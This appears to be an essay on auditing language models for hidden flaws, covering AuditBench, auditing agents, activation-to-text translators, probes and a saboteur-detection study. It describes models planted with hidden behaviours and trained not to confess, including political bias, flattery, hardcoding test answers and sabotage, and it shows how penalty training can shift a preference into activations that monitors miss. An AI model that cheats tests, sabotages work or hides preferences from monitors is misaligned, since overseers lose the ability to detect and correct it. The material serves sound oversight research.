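*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded. This is encouraging, but four teams is a small sample, and people who know the answer cannot repeat the exercise. Later studies used AI agents as auditors because the agents can start afresh any number of times.

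Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, examine its activations and search its training data. The agent found the motive in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first hypotheses, and combining the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. If ten runs each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would find the motive 75% of the time, but somebody would still have to pick out the right report, which is probably difficult too.

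Anthropic found that both the internal tools and the data search were key to winning. The activations might therefore have helped mainly by leading the agent to the documents that described the flaw. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took away the training data and gave agents a new tool, a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these agents found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without the new tool found it in less than 3% of runs, even with other internal tools.

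Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the motive that connected those biases. The text tool helped agents make that connection, but it did not help them find significantly more of the odd behaviours.

Reading the right data could work better than either tool. When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the text tool added nothing. Overseers of a model that judges research should therefore examine its training pairs first, if they have access to the pairs, using a method like the one Movva and colleagues applied to reward models.

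### Methods that do not look inside

*AuditBench* compared more methods on a wider range of flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The models learned these behaviours from example conversations or from documents describing them, and were then trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

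| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful methods, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent, and none of these methods uses activations. The tools that do use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

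Looking inside a research-value model may still be useful. The three best methods get a language model to write something revealing, so they would not work on a model that produces only a score. The closest equivalent would be to vary thousands of proposals and record how the score changes. This study does not show whether concept extraction would work better than that.

The agents also struggled to use the evidence they had. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An overseer with an accurate concept might likewise never think of the right question to ask about it.

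A person seems to have been better at following up such clues in another test. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Samuel Bowman, who did not know which were which, had two hours to examine the results of about 2,100 automated test conversations, and he classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor's own report and average scores had singled out only one saboteur. Evidence against the other two was lost in the averages, but Bowman found it by reading the individual conversations with the most worrying scores.

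That audit looked only at behaviour, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. It still suggests that overseers of research should read the proposals where a concept has the largest effect. A concept's average effect over thousands of proposals may be tiny even if it decides a few important ones.

The auditors in these experiments could also recognise a flaw once they saw it, since behaviour such as adding chocolate to every recipe is plainly strange. Scientists might not find it strange that a model favours fashionable topics, because many of them may favour the same topics. The auditors' success at finding planted flaws is therefore weak evidence that overseers would notice a bad preference they share.

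### Can overseers trust a translation of the activations?

Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of how networks produce their behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic has translated activations into text when auditing two models before release, but it warns that the translations can be wrong and that they cost too much for large-scale monitoring during training.

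One reason for the shift is that auditors may learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Overseers of a research-value model that gives only a score would have no written reasoning to read.

A natural language autoencoder uses two further copies of the model under study. One turns a list of activations h into a short text, and the other uses only that text to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

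‖h − ĥ‖².

If the text leaves out something important, the second copy should rebuild the activations less accurately. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This training rewards text that helps with reconstruction, and such text can still contain false statements. In one test, the model had to complete a rhyme about someone grabbing a carrot. The translation correctly mentioned a rabbit, which the model then used as its rhyme, but also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the input. Anyone can catch that mistake by reading the input, but a false statement about why the model prefers one proposal would be much harder to catch.

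Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across translations and tries to confirm them by other methods. In the rhyming test, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the translation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then often rhymed with "mouse" or "house", which is evidence that the translation had identified something the model was using, though the intervention worked only about half the time.

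Overseers who already know what to look for can use a probe, which takes fewer resources and leaves less room for made-up explanations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating on the task. Once someone suspected that a research-value model preferred fashionable topics, a probe for those topics could check every proposal the model scores.

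Neither kind of tool has a long track record. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

### Training can hide a preference

Developers who find a bad preference could try to train it away by adding a penalty whenever a proposal scores highly on the concept vector. Training can lower that penalty by removing the preference, but it can also do so by moving the information to activations that the vector does not measure.

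Suppose a layer has three activations, the concept vector for fashionable topics is (1, 0, 0), and later layers compute the model's score as

r = 2x₁ + x₃.

A fashionable proposal with activations (1, 0, 0.5) scores 1 on the concept and gets r = 2.5. After training with the penalty, the same proposal might produce (0, 1, 0.5), while the later layers now compute

r = 2x₂ + x₃.

The concept score has fallen to zero, but r is still 2.5, so the bad preference remains and the developers have lost their means of detecting it.

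This outcome is especially likely if the training data still reward the preference. If fashionable projects do attract more citations, a model trained to predict citations becomes less accurate when it ignores fashion. Hiding the information avoids the penalty without losing accuracy.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a related problem when training the translator itself. In some early runs, its text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. They prevented this by first training the translator to write summaries, but they expect that enough further training would still make the text unreadable.

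Changing the training data is safer because it removes the cause of the preference. Movva and colleagues did this when they reversed some of the choices used to train a reward model. Developers would then need to find the concept vector again in the retrained model, since the old one may no longer work. They should also test the model on pairs of proposals that differ in how fashionable they are but in little else.

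Selection can cause a milder form of the same problem. If developers train 20 versions and keep the one with the lowest concept score, they may have chosen the version in which the vector works worst. To guard against this, they could keep some tests out of training and selection and use them only on the finished model.

### When a partial explanation is useful

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving practical problems directly.

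For example, Anthropic investigated why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Translations of the model's activations suggested that it had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. The translations of the activations gave only part of the explanation and could have been wrong, but anyone could read the faulty examples.

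An overseer might stop looking once an explanation seems good enough. Something like this happened to the AI agents in *AuditBench* that received another auditor's summaries. They questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without summaries, and half of them spent those questions on ideas taken from the summaries. They found some behaviours that the other agents missed, but did worse overall. Pushing activations towards honesty did even more harm, because the models often produced false confessions, which the agents pursued.

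These were AI agents, and people might be more careful. But checking an explanation of a research preference would be harder than looking through training data for mistranslated examples. A project's results might take years, and a plausible explanation could go unchallenged until then.

Partial explanations are therefore most useful as leads that people can check by other means. An audit that finds nothing is much less useful. Suppose one in five research-value models had a seriously misleading preference, and an audit caught 15% of those models with no false alarms. A model that passed would still have a 17.5% chance of having such a preference, down from 20% before the audit.
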